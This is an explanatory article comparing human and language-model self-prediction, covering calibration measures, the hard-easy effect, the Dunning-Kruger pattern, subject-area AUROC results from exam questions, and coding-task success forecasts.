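# Do language models predict their own success the way people do? Subject areas, difficulty and the Dunning-Kruger pattern

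## What is known about people, and how self-prediction is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a question and then estimate the chance that the answer is correct, say 85%. They can also estimate their chance of success before starting a longer job, such as fixing a fault in a program. A *stated confidence* is the probability of being right, or of succeeding, that a person or a model gives when asked. Whether these estimates are informative matters to people who give work to a model, because they may have little else to help them decide which results to check, or whether to give the model the job at all.

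People have been asked to put numbers on their confidence for much longer than models have. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) cites W. Ernest Cooke, the Government Astronomer for Western Australia, who argued in 1906 that every weather prediction should carry a number showing how certain it was. Psychologists have since developed ways to score such numbers and catalogued the errors people make, and both are useful for studying models. The comparison with people also matters because models learn from text that people wrote, much of which includes statements of how sure they are. A model might therefore reproduce human habits of confidence without sharing whatever causes them in people.

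### Which tasks people judge themselves well on

Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, pooled 22 meta-analyses (studies that combine earlier studies) of how well people's ratings of their own ability match their measured performance. These covered schoolwork, job skills, sport, medicine, memory and foreign languages. Each meta-analysis gives a correlation, which is 0 if self-ratings and performance are unrelated and 1 if they rise together perfectly. The mean was .29, and 21 of the 22 values lay between .09 and .39. Squaring the mean shows that self-ratings account for about 8% of the differences in performance between people.

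The correlation varied with the task and with the way researchers asked:

| Comparison | Correlation | Meta-analyses behind each figure |
|---|---|---|
| Result scored objectively / by a judge | .30 / .22 | 4 |
| Familiar / unfamiliar task | .32 / .26 | 2 |
| Simple / moderately complex / complex task | .32 / .21 / .20 | 2 |
| Question about a specific / a general ability | .28 / .18 | 7 |
| Self-rating before / after the task | .27 / .29 | 4 |

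Zell and Krizan describe these differences but did not test whether they could be due to chance. The top row is closest to the common idea that people know themselves better in exact fields, but it depends on one of the four meta-analyses with objective scoring. That meta-analysis covers language skills, and its correlation of .63 is far higher than any other in the collection. The other three average about .19, which is lower than the figure for judged results. Zell and Krizan also raise another possible explanation for the gap. A supervisor's rating is a noisy measure of performance, and noise lowers a correlation even when people's self-knowledge is just as good.

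A correlation also does not measure bias. If everyone overrated their test score by exactly 30 points, the correlation would still be a perfect 1. Because it compares people with one another, it does not show whether any one person can tell their good answers from their bad ones, which is closer to what experimenters usually test in language models.

So the human evidence for "better in well-defined fields" is thinner than one might expect. Part of the trouble is the phrase, which runs together three properties of a task:

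- The result can be *checked*: a fixed procedure, such as a calculation or a unit test (a small program that tries out another program), marks it right or wrong.
- The performer knows the *standard in advance*, and so can tell while working what will count as success.
- The performer has had *feedback*, meaning that she has learned how her earlier attempts turned out.

A task can have a checkable result, a known standard or feedback without having all three. A programmer whose code must pass tests she has not seen has a checkable result but does not fully know the standard. A student who writes an essay to a published marking scheme knows the standard, but the mark still depends on an examiner's judgement. Telling from someone's face whether he is lying has a definite right answer and an obvious standard, but in ordinary life people rarely find out whether they were right. Zell and Krizan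 give this as their example of a skill without feedback, and the correlation for nonverbal skills is the lowest of the 22, at .09. Language learning and weather forecasting have all three properties. Lichtenstein and colleagues single out weather forecasters, who attach probabilities to their forecasts every day, as people whose probabilities are quite accurate.

On this reading, feedback might matter more than whether a task can be checked, though two extreme cases cannot settle the question. A model gets its feedback in training or from results that appear in the conversation, rather than from a career of daily forecasts. It may never have had a useful signal about its own success on a given kind of task, even when the answers can be checked.

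### Hard and easy questions

In a series of experiments published in 1977, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people to choose between two possible answers to each question and state the probability that their choice was right, from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%. *Overconfidence* is the mean stated confidence minus the success rate, and a negative value is *underconfidence*.

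Lichtenstein and colleagues summarise 16 such experiments, in which the share of right answers ranged from 43% to 92%, while mean confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. The two were closely correlated (.91), so subjects did notice when a test was harder, but they adjusted their confidence too little. Subjects must have been overconfident by at least 22 points in the experiment with 43% right answers, and underconfident by at least 6 in the one with 92%. This is the *hard-easy effect*, in which people are overconfident on hard tasks and less overconfident, or underconfident, on easy ones. The psychologist Merkle calls it a ubiquitous finding of confidence research.

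Experimenters can exaggerate the hard-easy effect if they classify questions by how often subjects in the same experiment answered them correctly. Questions on which subjects guessed luckily then count as easy and those on which they guessed unluckily count as hard, which enlarges the effect for no psychological reason. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, say that their own earlier method had this flaw, so they set difficulty beforehand instead. Their 500 questions asked which of two places has more people (Las Vegas or Miami, for example), which of two cities is farther from a third, or which of two historical events came first. Each question compares two numbers, and should be harder when the numbers are closer. They used the half with the larger ratios as the easy test.

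The sorting worked: subjects got 81.4% of the easy questions right and 57.8% of the hard ones. The effect survived too. The 12 subjects without any training were overconfident by 5.7 points overall, yet ten of them were underconfident on the easy half. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimate that this group's confidence would match its success on a test with about 78% right answers, close to the figure of about 80% from 1977. (They add that regression towards the mean, a purely statistical tendency, could produce the same picture.)

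### The weakest performers

The best-known result about human self-judgement comes from giving people of different skill the same test. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) tested Cornell undergraduates on humour, logic and grammar. For humour, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and the researchers scored them by how well their ratings matched those of professional comedians. For logic, 45 students answered 20 questions from a preparation guide for the law school entrance exam, and for grammar, 84 students took a 20-question test of standard written English. After each test, the students estimated their rank among their peers. After the logic and grammar tests, they also estimated how many questions they had got right.

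Kruger and Dunning then split the students into quarters by score. Students in the bottom quarter stood on average at the 12th percentile, ahead of only 12% of their peers, but put themselves at the 62nd. Students' estimates of their raw scores are easier to interpret because they don't depend on guesses about other people. On the logic test, the bottom quarter got 9.6 questions right and estimated 14.2, while the top quarter got 16.9 right and estimated 14.0, so the two groups gave nearly the same estimate despite their different scores. On the grammar test, estimates rose somewhat with skill. The bottom quarter got 9.2 right and estimated 12.9, and the top quarter got 16.4 right and estimated 16.9.

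Kruger and Dunning argue that people often need the same skill to recognise a right answer as to produce one, so those who lack it make mistakes and also fail to see them. Others doubt this explanation, and Kruger and Dunning themselves grant that regression to the mean "virtually guarantees" some result of this kind. An article in Scientific American also objects that ranking people against their peers greatly exaggerates how far the weakest performers misjudge themselves. It is therefore safer to use *Dunning-Kruger pattern* only for the observation that the weakest performers overestimate their performance most, and to leave the cause open.

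### Four measures on ten answers

Overconfidence is one way to score stated confidence, and it can look good while the numbers are bad. The easiest way to see this is to compute the usual measures on one small set of data. Take ten invented answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Success rate | Confidence minus success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | +15 points |
| 60% | 4 | 3 | 75% | −15 points |
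| 30% | 2 | 0 | 0% | +30 points |

Mean confidence is 66% and six of the ten answers are right, so **overconfidence** is 6 points. The difference is small because the error on the answers given 60% confidence cancels much of the error on the others.

**Calibration** is agreement between stated probabilities and success rates within each group: of the answers given 80%, 80% are right. None of the three groups here comes close. The usual summary is the **expected calibration error** (ECE), the average size of the gap, ignoring its sign, with each group weighted by its number of answers. Here it is 0.4 × 15 + 0.4 × 15 + 0.2 × 30 = 18 points, three times the overconfidence. (The formula is an old one. Lichtenstein and colleagues list it as the "mean absolute discrepancy score" that Adams and Adams used in 1961.)

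ECE depends on how the analyst groups the answers. If all answers above 50% were put in one group, its eight answers would have a mean confidence of 75% and a success rate of 75%, so the gap would be zero and the ECE would be 6 instead of 18. Small groups can make ECE too high. Two answers can only have a success rate of 0%, 50% or 100%, so a pair given 30% confidence must show a gap even if each answer really had a 30% chance of being correct.

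**Discrimination** is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"), which is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. Here there are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 15, the lower in 3, and the same in 6, so the AUROC is (15 + 6/2) / 24 = 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

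Subtracting 6 points from every stated confidence reduces overconfidence to zero, but ECE only falls from 18 to 16.8, and AUROC stays the same because the order of the answers does not change. Replacing all ten numbers with 60% reduces both overconfidence and ECE to zero, but AUROC drops to 0.5. The speaker is then perfectly calibrated, but knows only the average accuracy and cannot tell which answers are more likely to be right. A calibration figure is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge without a discrimination figure.

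People show the opposite combination, with some discrimination but poor calibration. In typical figures from Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), about 60% of answers given with 70% confidence are right, and about 75% of those given with 90% confidence. More confident answers are right more often, but the difference in accuracy is smaller than the difference in stated confidence. Subjects were willing to bet money on answers they called absolutely certain, but about a fifth of those answers were wrong.

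All the measures apply to both an *advance estimate*, which the speaker gives before attempting the task, and an *after-the-fact estimate*, which comes once the answer or the work exists. An advance estimate is a forecast and has to rest on some idea of what one can usually do. An after-the-fact estimate can also draw on the work itself, such as a step that failed or an answer that contradicts the question, and to that extent it is closer to marking than to self-prediction. Only the advance estimate is useful for deciding whether to hand over a job. Zell and Krizan's figures of .27 before and .29 after suggest that people improve much less after the fact than one would expect. Zell and Krizan point to experiments in which people with a low opinion of themselves found the same test harder, so their old opinion affected how they interpreted the new evidence. The human results on difficulty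 and skill both come from after-the-fact estimates, since Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's subjects chose an answer before estimating and Kruger and Dunning's students had finished the test.

### Responsiveness, and the speaker who always says 95%

None of this yet explains how a speaker can look excellent in one field and terrible in another. A little algebra does. Suppose that across tasks, stated confidence follows the success rate along a straight line:

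confidence = *a* + *b* × success rate

The slope *b* is *responsiveness*: how far stated confidence moves when the real chance of success moves by one point. The constant *a* sets the general level. Subtracting the success rate from both sides gives

overconfidence = *a* − (1 − *b*) × success rate

When *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, overconfidence is zero everywhere. When *b* is below 1, overconfidence shrinks as tasks get easier (the hard-easy effect) and crosses zero where the success rate equals *a* / (1 − *b*).

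In the extreme case, *b* = 0 and *a* = 95%, so the speaker predicts 95% for every task. Its overconfidence is 1 point in a field where it succeeds 94% of the time and 35 points in a field where it succeeds 60% of the time. The difference comes entirely from the success rates, and the predictions carry no information about how the speaker performs in either field. Someone who saw only the two overconfidence figures might wrongly conclude that the speaker judges its own ability very well in arithmetic, say, and badly in law.

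Human beings fall in between. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff computed *b* directly, as the difference in mean confidence between the easy and the hard test divided by the difference in success. It averaged .37 for their untrained subjects. For eight experts, who were researchers and assistants familiar with the literature on overconfidence (the two authors among them), it was .60. Combining these slopes with each group's overall averages gives an *a* of about 49% for the untrained and 23% for the experts. As a check, the formula then puts the untrained group's crossing point at 77.5%, against the 78% that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated from their data. Extending the lines to the two imaginary fields gives this:

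| Speaker | *b* | Overconfidence at 94% success | Overconfidence at 60% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 95% | 0 | +1 point | +35 points |
| Untrained people | .37 | −10 points | +11 points |
| Experts on confidence | .60 | −14 points | −1 point |

In the easy field the ranking is reversed, with the speaker who has no self-knowledge first and the experts last. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also concluded from their own results that one cannot call one group better calibrated than another without taking difficulty into account.

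They also tested 15 people who had earlier completed between 3 and 11 training sessions, each followed by individual feedback on their calibration. This group had the best calibration of the three, but its responsiveness was .30, no better than that of members of the general public. Training had apparently lowered their stated confidence without tying it more closely to the difficulty of the question. Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983), in *Categorical Confidence*, suspected that the few methods that had reduced overconfidence had likewise lowered people's confidence without improving their feeling for how much they know. A lower *a* helps as long as the tests stay equally hard, but stops helping when their difficulty changes. The same doubt applies to a language model trained to sound less sure.

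The formula works across performers as well as across tasks. Between the bottom and top quarters of Kruger and Dunning's logic test the true score rose by 7.3 questions and the estimate fell by 0.2, so *b* is about zero; on the grammar test it is about .56. If every student simply says 14 out of 20, the weakest will overestimate most and the strongest will underestimate, and the Dunning-Kruger pattern appears without any special blindness among the weak. (Grouping students by the same score that one then compares with their estimates also flattens the slope, so these values are probably too low.)

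Responsiveness is also an incomplete measure, because it does not show whether a speaker can tell which questions within a subject it will get right. This matters when researchers pool subject areas. A speaker might know only that it gets 94% of arithmetic questions and 60% of law questions right, and state the matching figure each time. Its responsiveness is 1, and its overconfidence and ECE are both zero. Its AUROC is 0.5 within each subject, because it cannot tell one question from the next. But if a researcher pools 100 questions from each subject, the AUROC is 0.74, almost the same as for the ten answers above.

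## Exam questions: confidence by subject area in 33 models

Overconfidence depends mostly on the success rate, so comparing subject areas requires a discrimination figure for each. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) provides these figures for 33 language models that answered the same exam questions. The results below come from the corrected version, which Cacioli published after finding errors in the first.

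The questions come from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a widely used set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Cacioli left out one subject that fitted two groups, sorted the other 56 into six groups and drew 250 questions from each group, 1,500 in all. The models ranged from Google's tiny Gemma 3 1B, which got 39% right, to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which got 95%. Cacioli told the models to answer each question with a letter from A to D and then a confidence from 0 ("pure guess") to 100 ("certain"), in exactly that format. The models therefore rated their confidence after answering, but they usually had no written work to refer to because Cacioli did not ask for reasoning.

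Someone who guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, so a scale on which a guess counts as 0 doesn't strictly measure probability. AUROC is unaffected, because it depends only on the order of the ratings.

| Subject group | Mean AUROC | Models with their highest score here | Models with their lowest score here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 15 | 0 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 7 | 5 |
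| Social and moral | 0.697 | 4 | 9 |
| Humanities and comprehension | 0.688 | 4 | 4 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 1 | 8 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 2 | 7 |

The models' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones best on applied questions and worst on formal ones. Most people would expect the reverse, because a calculation is clearly right or wrong and has steps a person can recheck, while a question about professional practice seems to offer less to check an answer against.

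Differences in difficulty don't explain the order either. Models got 82.8% of the applied questions right, the lowest figure of the six subject areas, and 92.2% of the humanities questions, the highest.

All 1,500 questions have an answer key, so answers in law can be checked as easily as answers in algebra. The Atlas can therefore test whether models predict their own success better in mathematics than in law, but it cannot compare exam questions with open-ended work.

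### How firm the ranking is

The order of the groups is only weakly consistent across the 33 models. Kendall's *W*, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), is .171. The agreement is still statistically significant (p < .0001), because even weak agreement can be detected with 33 rankings. However, the rankings are not fully independent. Cacioli found that models from the same developer tend to have similar strengths and weaknesses, and eight of the 33 are versions of Claude.

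Cacioli compared the groups in pairs, correcting for the number of comparisons, and found that the applied group scored reliably higher than four of the others, but not factual recall (p = .14). No other pair differed reliably. The evidence that the applied group scores high is therefore much stronger than the evidence that formal reasoning scores lowest, since formal reasoning was clearly below only the applied group.

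Even the applied group's lead might not hold for new subjects, though it would probably hold for new questions from the same subjects. When Cacioli redrew the questions at random 500 times, the applied group came first every time. Cacioli also ranked the 47 subjects in which the models made enough errors for a ranking, with 1 as the best. The seven applied subjects had an average rank of 19.6, the nine science subjects 21.1 and the eleven formal subjects 28.8. The applied subjects did not rank significantly above the other two groups combined (p = .18). How well a model discriminates in one applied subject is also no better a guide to its score in another applied subject than to its score in a subject from a different group.

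Applied and science subjects are nearly level when scored one at a time but 0.088 apart when scored as groups. Pooling might explain this, as in the earlier example of arithmetic and law, though Cacioli did not test it. The applied group mixes fields such as law, medicine and accounting, so a model could raise its AUROC just by assigning lower confidence to its weaker fields.

Skill is another possible confounder. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) argues that discrimination depends heavily on ability at the task, so a difference in discrimination may only reflect a difference in ability. Cacioli's data rule out the simplest version of this confound, because within models, accuracy and AUROC are unrelated across the six groups (r = .01). The mix of questions in each group could still affect the results.

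The scores of single models are much less reliable than the averages, because AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones and strong models make few mistakes on MMLU. The typical combination of one model and one subject group has 20 errors, and 28 of the 198 combinations have fewer than ten. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.743 on formal questions, but it made only eight errors, so the 95% interval runs from 0.446 to 0.977. Cacioli reran GLM-5 on the same questions three months later. On the 598 questions common to both runs, its formal score rose from 0.609 (three errors) to 0.757 (five errors), and its science score rose from 0.555 (three errors) to 0.709 (four errors).

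Cacioli checked whether imprecise scores like these had produced the ranking. Excluding them kept the applied group first and formal and science last. Weighting every score by its precision did the same and put science at 0.534, but that figure is not very reliable. Judging by the published intervals, nearly half the weight for science comes from one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 0.485 with an interval less than 0.03 wide. It made only seven errors in science. An interval that narrow would be expected if the model had given almost every science answer the same confidence, and it provides little information about the other 32 models.

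Differences between models are larger and more stable than differences between subjects. Over all questions, AUROC runs from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, no better than guessing, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. When Cacioli split the questions into random halves, the models' scores on the two halves correlated at 0.868. For a single model's pattern across the six subject groups, the correlation between halves was about 0.16. Someone choosing a model for its self-knowledge can learn something from its overall score but hardly anything from its apparent strengths by subject.

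### Answers without working

Cacioli suggests that applied questions often depend on a specific piece of knowledge, which a model either has or lacks, while on a formal question a model can reach a wrong answer through plausible steps. The test format may add to the difficulty. When a model answers a multi-step problem with a single letter, it writes no steps that could reveal a mistake, so it has to base its confidence on something like how familiar the problem looks. Skipping the working matters much less for a recall question.

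The Atlas contains a partial test, because the required format didn't stop models built to reason from doing so. Qwen offers Qwen3 Next 80B in two versions, one trained to reason before answering and one that answers directly. On the 250 formal questions, the direct version made 46 errors and the reasoning version made 8. AUROC was 0.585 for the direct version and 0.644 for the reasoning version, but the interval for the latter is 0.443 to 0.838. Reasoning clearly improved the answers, but it left too few errors to tell whether it also improved the confidence estimates.

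Two studies of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, reach different conclusions about mathematics. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models with a prompt that asked for a short step-by-step analysis, then an answer, then a confidence score. They report that AUROC was over 10% higher on what they call reasoning subjects (mathematics, physics, biology and health) than on knowledge subjects (law, philosophy, history and psychology). Their main figures are based on a second model's ratings of how hedged each answer's wording was, but they say the pattern also held for the confidence scores that the tested models gave.

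Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025), in *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers*, tested four models that gave short answers without writing out any working. They measured doubt by how widely each model's probabilities were spread over the possible answers, rather than by asking the model for a confidence. For Microsoft's Phi-4, this signal had an AUROC of 0.73 in biology, 0.55 in mathematics and 0.50 in law. They also had another model label each question by how many reasoning steps it needed. In all four models, the signal worked worse on questions that needed many steps than on those that needed few. For the largest model, Qwen 72B, the AUROC was 0.73 on questions with many steps and 0.79 on those with few.

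Biology does well in both studies and law does badly, while mathematics is in the better group only where the models wrote out some working. That fits the missing-steps explanation, though the studies also differ in their models and in how they measured confidence. Tao and colleagues compared only selected subjects, leaving out chemistry and engineering among others, and had to discard an average of 17% of the responses. Some of these reached the length limit partway through the reasoning, so the discarded responses may include many answers to long and difficult problems.

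Neither study fully matches the Atlas, because law is near the bottom in both and Cacioli counts it as an applied subject. Health, which is in Tao and colleagues' better group, would also count as applied. A heading like "applied and professional" can hide large differences between its fields, which is another reason to take the subject-level result seriously.

Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, comes closer to isolating the effect of working, because the same two models rated each problem before and after solving it step by step. The problems were 500 mathematics questions from an online forum, 400 logic puzzles and 750 trivia questions. AUROC changed as follows:

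| Model and task | Before solving | After solving |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.767 | 0.695 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.656 | 0.703 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 fits the explanation in mathematics, where its advance estimates were worthless and its later ones were the best in the table, but its score went down on logic puzzles. GPT-5.4 depended little on the working, since it scored 0.719 in mathematics before it started. The same model scored only 0.539 on formal questions in the Atlas, so the difference must come partly from the questions or the way the researchers asked. Kale also limited each response to 450 tokens (pieces of words). A solution that breaks off halfway is easy to recognise as a failure, which may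 have raised the scores of the later estimates in mathematics.

The ranking of subjects also depends on the measure. After solving, GPT-5.4 was best at discriminating between its right and wrong answers in mathematics and worst in trivia. But its calibration was best in trivia, with an expected calibration error of 19 points, compared with 32 in mathematics.

Missing steps cannot explain the low scores in science in every case. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, tested four small open models on trivia questions, which need no derivation, and measured confidence as the average probability of the words in each answer. In all four models, this confidence carried the least information about correctness in science and technology. Because the same researcher ran both studies, their agreement is weaker support than an independent replication would be.

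How a model is asked for its confidence can matter more than the subject area. Twenty of the Atlas models also took the test described in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026), in which a model answers a question, then chooses whether to keep or withdraw the answer and whether to bet on it. How well a model distinguished its correct answers from its wrong ones on that test was unrelated to how well it did so in the Atlas (a rank correlation of .00). DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers on that test, yet its stated confidence in the Atlas had an AUROC of 0.769. The two tests also use different questions, so the format may not be the only cause.

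### A profile made by the software

Version 1 of the Atlas reported that the confidence of GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, varied more than that of any other model but was almost unrelated to whether its answers were right (AUROC 0.530). Since the much smaller GPT-oss-20B did far better, Cacioli inferred that how a developer trains a model matters more than its size.

The model did not give most of those numbers itself. A parser searched each response for a confidence and filled in 50 when it found none, as it did for 980 of the model's 1,500 responses. In the 518 responses with a readable answer and a confidence the model stated, AUROC is 0.800.

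A rough calculation shows how the filler produced the false result. The model was right about 90% of the time whether or not it gave a confidence, so the filled-in values were unrelated to correctness. In about 12% of the pairs of a right and a wrong answer, both had real values, and the right answer had the higher one 80% of the time. In about 43%, both had a 50, a tie that counts as half. In the remaining 45% or so, one answer had a real value and the other a 50. If real values were nearly always above 50, the right answer had the higher value in half of these pairs. The total is 0.12 × 0.80 + 0.43 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.5, or about 0.54, close to the 0.530 that Cacioli first published. The filler also explains the large variation, because it added hundreds of 50s to a set of much higher numbers.

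Version 2 withdraws the description and the conclusion about training. The corrected 0.800 is also uncertain. The model didn't state its confidence on 59% of the science questions and 74% of the factual ones, so the remaining answers are not a random sample. Excluding the model doesn't change the order of the subject groups.

The trivia study had a similar problem. Its scoring program missed right answers embedded in longer sentences, overlooking 53% of one model's right answers but only 26% of another's. After correcting this, Cacioli had to abandon the earlier finding that confidence was more informative in less accurate models, but the low result for science and technology still held.

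### Better judgement or fewer mistakes

A new model can have a higher AUROC than its predecessor without lowering its confidence on any question it still gets wrong. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence to all its right answers and to five of its ten wrong answers, and 70% to the other five. Its AUROC is 0.75. If the next version correctly answers the five questions that the old one got wrong at 95%, and nothing else changes, AUROC rises to 1. Cacioli calls this error removal and distinguishes it from a monitoring gain, in which the newer model lowers its confidence on errors that it still makes.

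To separate the two, Cacioli took the questions that an older model had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70 and looked at what its successor did with them:

| | Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B | Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC over all questions | 0.565 to 0.771 | 0.708 to 0.798 |
| Confident errors of the older model | 321 | 80 |
| Share that the newer model got right | 82.6% | 35.0% |
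| Change in confidence where still wrong | −2.7 | −7.9 |

Gemma 4 mostly learned the answers. Its confidence barely fell on the remaining errors and averaged 90.8 on questions it newly got wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 made almost as many mistakes as Opus 4.1 (79 against 86) but was less confident in them, which Cacioli counts as a real gain in monitoring.

Some of that fall is expected, because Cacioli chose questions on which the older model was highly confident, and a second measurement tends to be less extreme. This effect is probably small, because in the same comparison between Opus 4.5 and 4.7, confidence on the remaining errors did not fall.

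The Gemma result is less clear-cut than the term "error removal" suggests. Nearly every error Gemma 3 27B made had a confidence of at least 70, so Gemma 4 didn't remove confident errors and keep doubtful ones, as in the invented example. Removing errors at random would leave AUROC unchanged. On the questions Gemma 3 got wrong, most of which Gemma 4 got right, mean confidence rose from 94.8 to 97.2. Gemma 4's mean confidence on its new mistakes was 90.8. A gap of about six points is enough to rank many correct answers above wrong ones, so Gemma 4's judgement probably improved somewhat too. That improvement would be of little use to someone who sees a confidence of 91 and has no reason to think it low.

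Opus 4.5 seems to have become better at recognising which questions are hard, without being able to tell which of its answers to them were correct. On the questions its predecessor got wrong, its confidence was about 8 points lower than its predecessor's, whether or not it answered them correctly. Its confidence averaged 77.9 on those it now got right and 81.2 on those it still got wrong.

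## Coding tasks: predicting success before and during the attempt

In most of the exam results so far, models estimated their success after answering, but someone deciding whether to give a model a programming job needs the estimate beforehand. Programming seems well suited to such forecasts because unit tests will eventually mark the result right or wrong. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, collected models' estimates both before they wrote any code and while they worked on longer jobs.

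### Before any code exists

The first experiment used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 short Python tasks. Each task is to write one function from a description of its inputs and outputs. Models from three families (Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude) read each task and estimated their probability of solving it in a single attempt. The prompt included an instruction not to solve the task yet and a warning that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". Each model then attempted the tasks in a separate run.

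Every model overestimated its success rate, but most models' predictions still did better than chance at separating the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Among Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and tended to have a higher AUROC, though most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. The Llama and GPT families showed no trend. For Claude, the rise in AUROC is better evidence of improved forecasts than the fall in overconfidence, though some of that rise may be error removal, as in the Atlas comparisons.

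A unit test at the end does not give the model a good forecast at the start, because the test only judges finished code. The model makes its forecast from the task description and whatever it has picked up about how often it succeeds at such tasks, and the test adds to neither. Barkan and colleagues used only coding tasks, so their experiment does not show whether models forecast their success better or worse in coding than in other fields. They also did not compare the models with human programmers. All the tasks are in Python, so the experiment does not show whether a model's confidence reflects differences in its skill between programming languages.

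Barkan and colleagues switched reasoning off in this experiment and the next. A model that reasons before it replies could solve such a short task in its hidden reasoning, and its estimate would then be about an answer it had already found. The results therefore apply to models that had to forecast without thinking the task through, and a model allowed to reason might do better. The models are also no longer new, as the latest, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025.

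### Nine contracts in a row

In the second experiment, the model played a software contractor who was offered nine contracts, one after another. Each contract was a BigCodeBench task that paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code, while declining cost nothing. The model gave its chance of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and was told the outcome. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the conversation, so the model could learn from them.

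Barkan and colleagues wanted every model to have the same chance of success, so they used only the 271 tasks that all the models had solved and the 193 that all had failed. They adjusted this selection slightly for GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. They then arranged the tasks in every possible order of solvable and unsolvable contracts. With nine contracts there are 2⁹ = 512 such orders, and half of all the contracts are solvable. The selection left out the 676 tasks on which the models differed. Solvable and unsolvable tasks are probably easier to tell apart here than in an ordinary mixture, so the AUROC values are not comparable with those from the first experiment.

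If a model accepts a share *h* of the solvable contracts and a share *f* of the unsolvable ones, its expected profit per contract in dollars is

profit = 0.5 × *h* − 0.5 × *f*

Accepting everything earns nothing on average, and so does declining everything. Perfect choices earn 50 cents per contract.

GPT-4.1's acceptance rate fell only slightly over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed around zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 at first accepted too many contracts, but by the fifth it accepted about half, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end. Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

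These gains came with little or no improvement in discrimination, and Sonnet 3.5's AUROC did not rise at all. Profit can increase anyway. Suppose a model gives only two figures, 95% and 85%. It gives the higher figure to 80% of the solvable contracts and 40% of the unsolvable ones, so its AUROC is 0.70. If it accepts everything above 80%, it takes every contract and earns nothing. If it accepts only those above 90%, *h* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.4, and it earns 20 cents per contract with the same AUROC. The profit comes from using a ranking the model already had. With an AUROC of 0.5, refusing more contracts would have earned it nothing.

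Every model's mean prediction was still above 50% at the ninth contract. Sonnet 3.5 changed in a similar way to the people Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had trained on confidence. In both cases, the estimates fell but did not track difficulty any better.

Some of this apparent learning may also come from following instructions. The prompt described accepting a contract and failing as a sign of overconfidence, and instructed the model to be more careful afterwards. GPT-4.1 had the same instructions and did not change its behavior, so they cannot be the whole explanation.

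Barkan and colleagues also found that a simple threshold on the stated probabilities predicted nearly all of the decisions, with models accepting above it and refusing below. With equal stakes, accepting pays on average whenever the chance of success is above 50%, but the models' thresholds were generally higher. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion. With a threshold of 80%, for instance, losing a dollar would have to count four times as much as winning one, because 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4. A high threshold would also explain why a small drop in confidence led to a large drop in acceptances, if many estimates lay just above it.

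A simpler explanation may be that the models act on a lower chance of success than they state, even though their stated probabilities and decisions are clearly related. If a model says 80% but decides as if its chance were even, it will refuse the same contracts without being averse to risk. The prompt also told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about, which raises the threshold for accepting one.

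Models were also overconfident when given a simpler choice. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), they decided for each query whether to solve it themselves or delegate it. Every model kept a larger share of queries than it could answer correctly, and some kept nearly all of them.

### Estimates after every tool call

Longer tasks give a model more information for predicting its success. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues used 499 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source Python projects. The model worked as an *agent*, which means that it ran commands, read the output and edited files until it submitted a fix. It could take up to 70 of these actions, known as tool calls. The model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding after every call, and again after submitting. The researchers told it that they were assessing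 the accuracy of these estimates rather than its success at the task.

Most models did not get better at estimating their success as they became familiar with each problem, although Barkan and colleagues had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Four of the ten models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning off) were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures after submitting than after their first tool call.

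Early in the attempt, the Sonnet models' confidence rose faster on tasks they went on to solve than on tasks they went on to fail, which raised AUROC. But confidence on the failed tasks kept rising, and the gap between the two groups shrank until AUROC was below its starting value. For several of these models, AUROC partly recovered when they reflected on the fix they had submitted.

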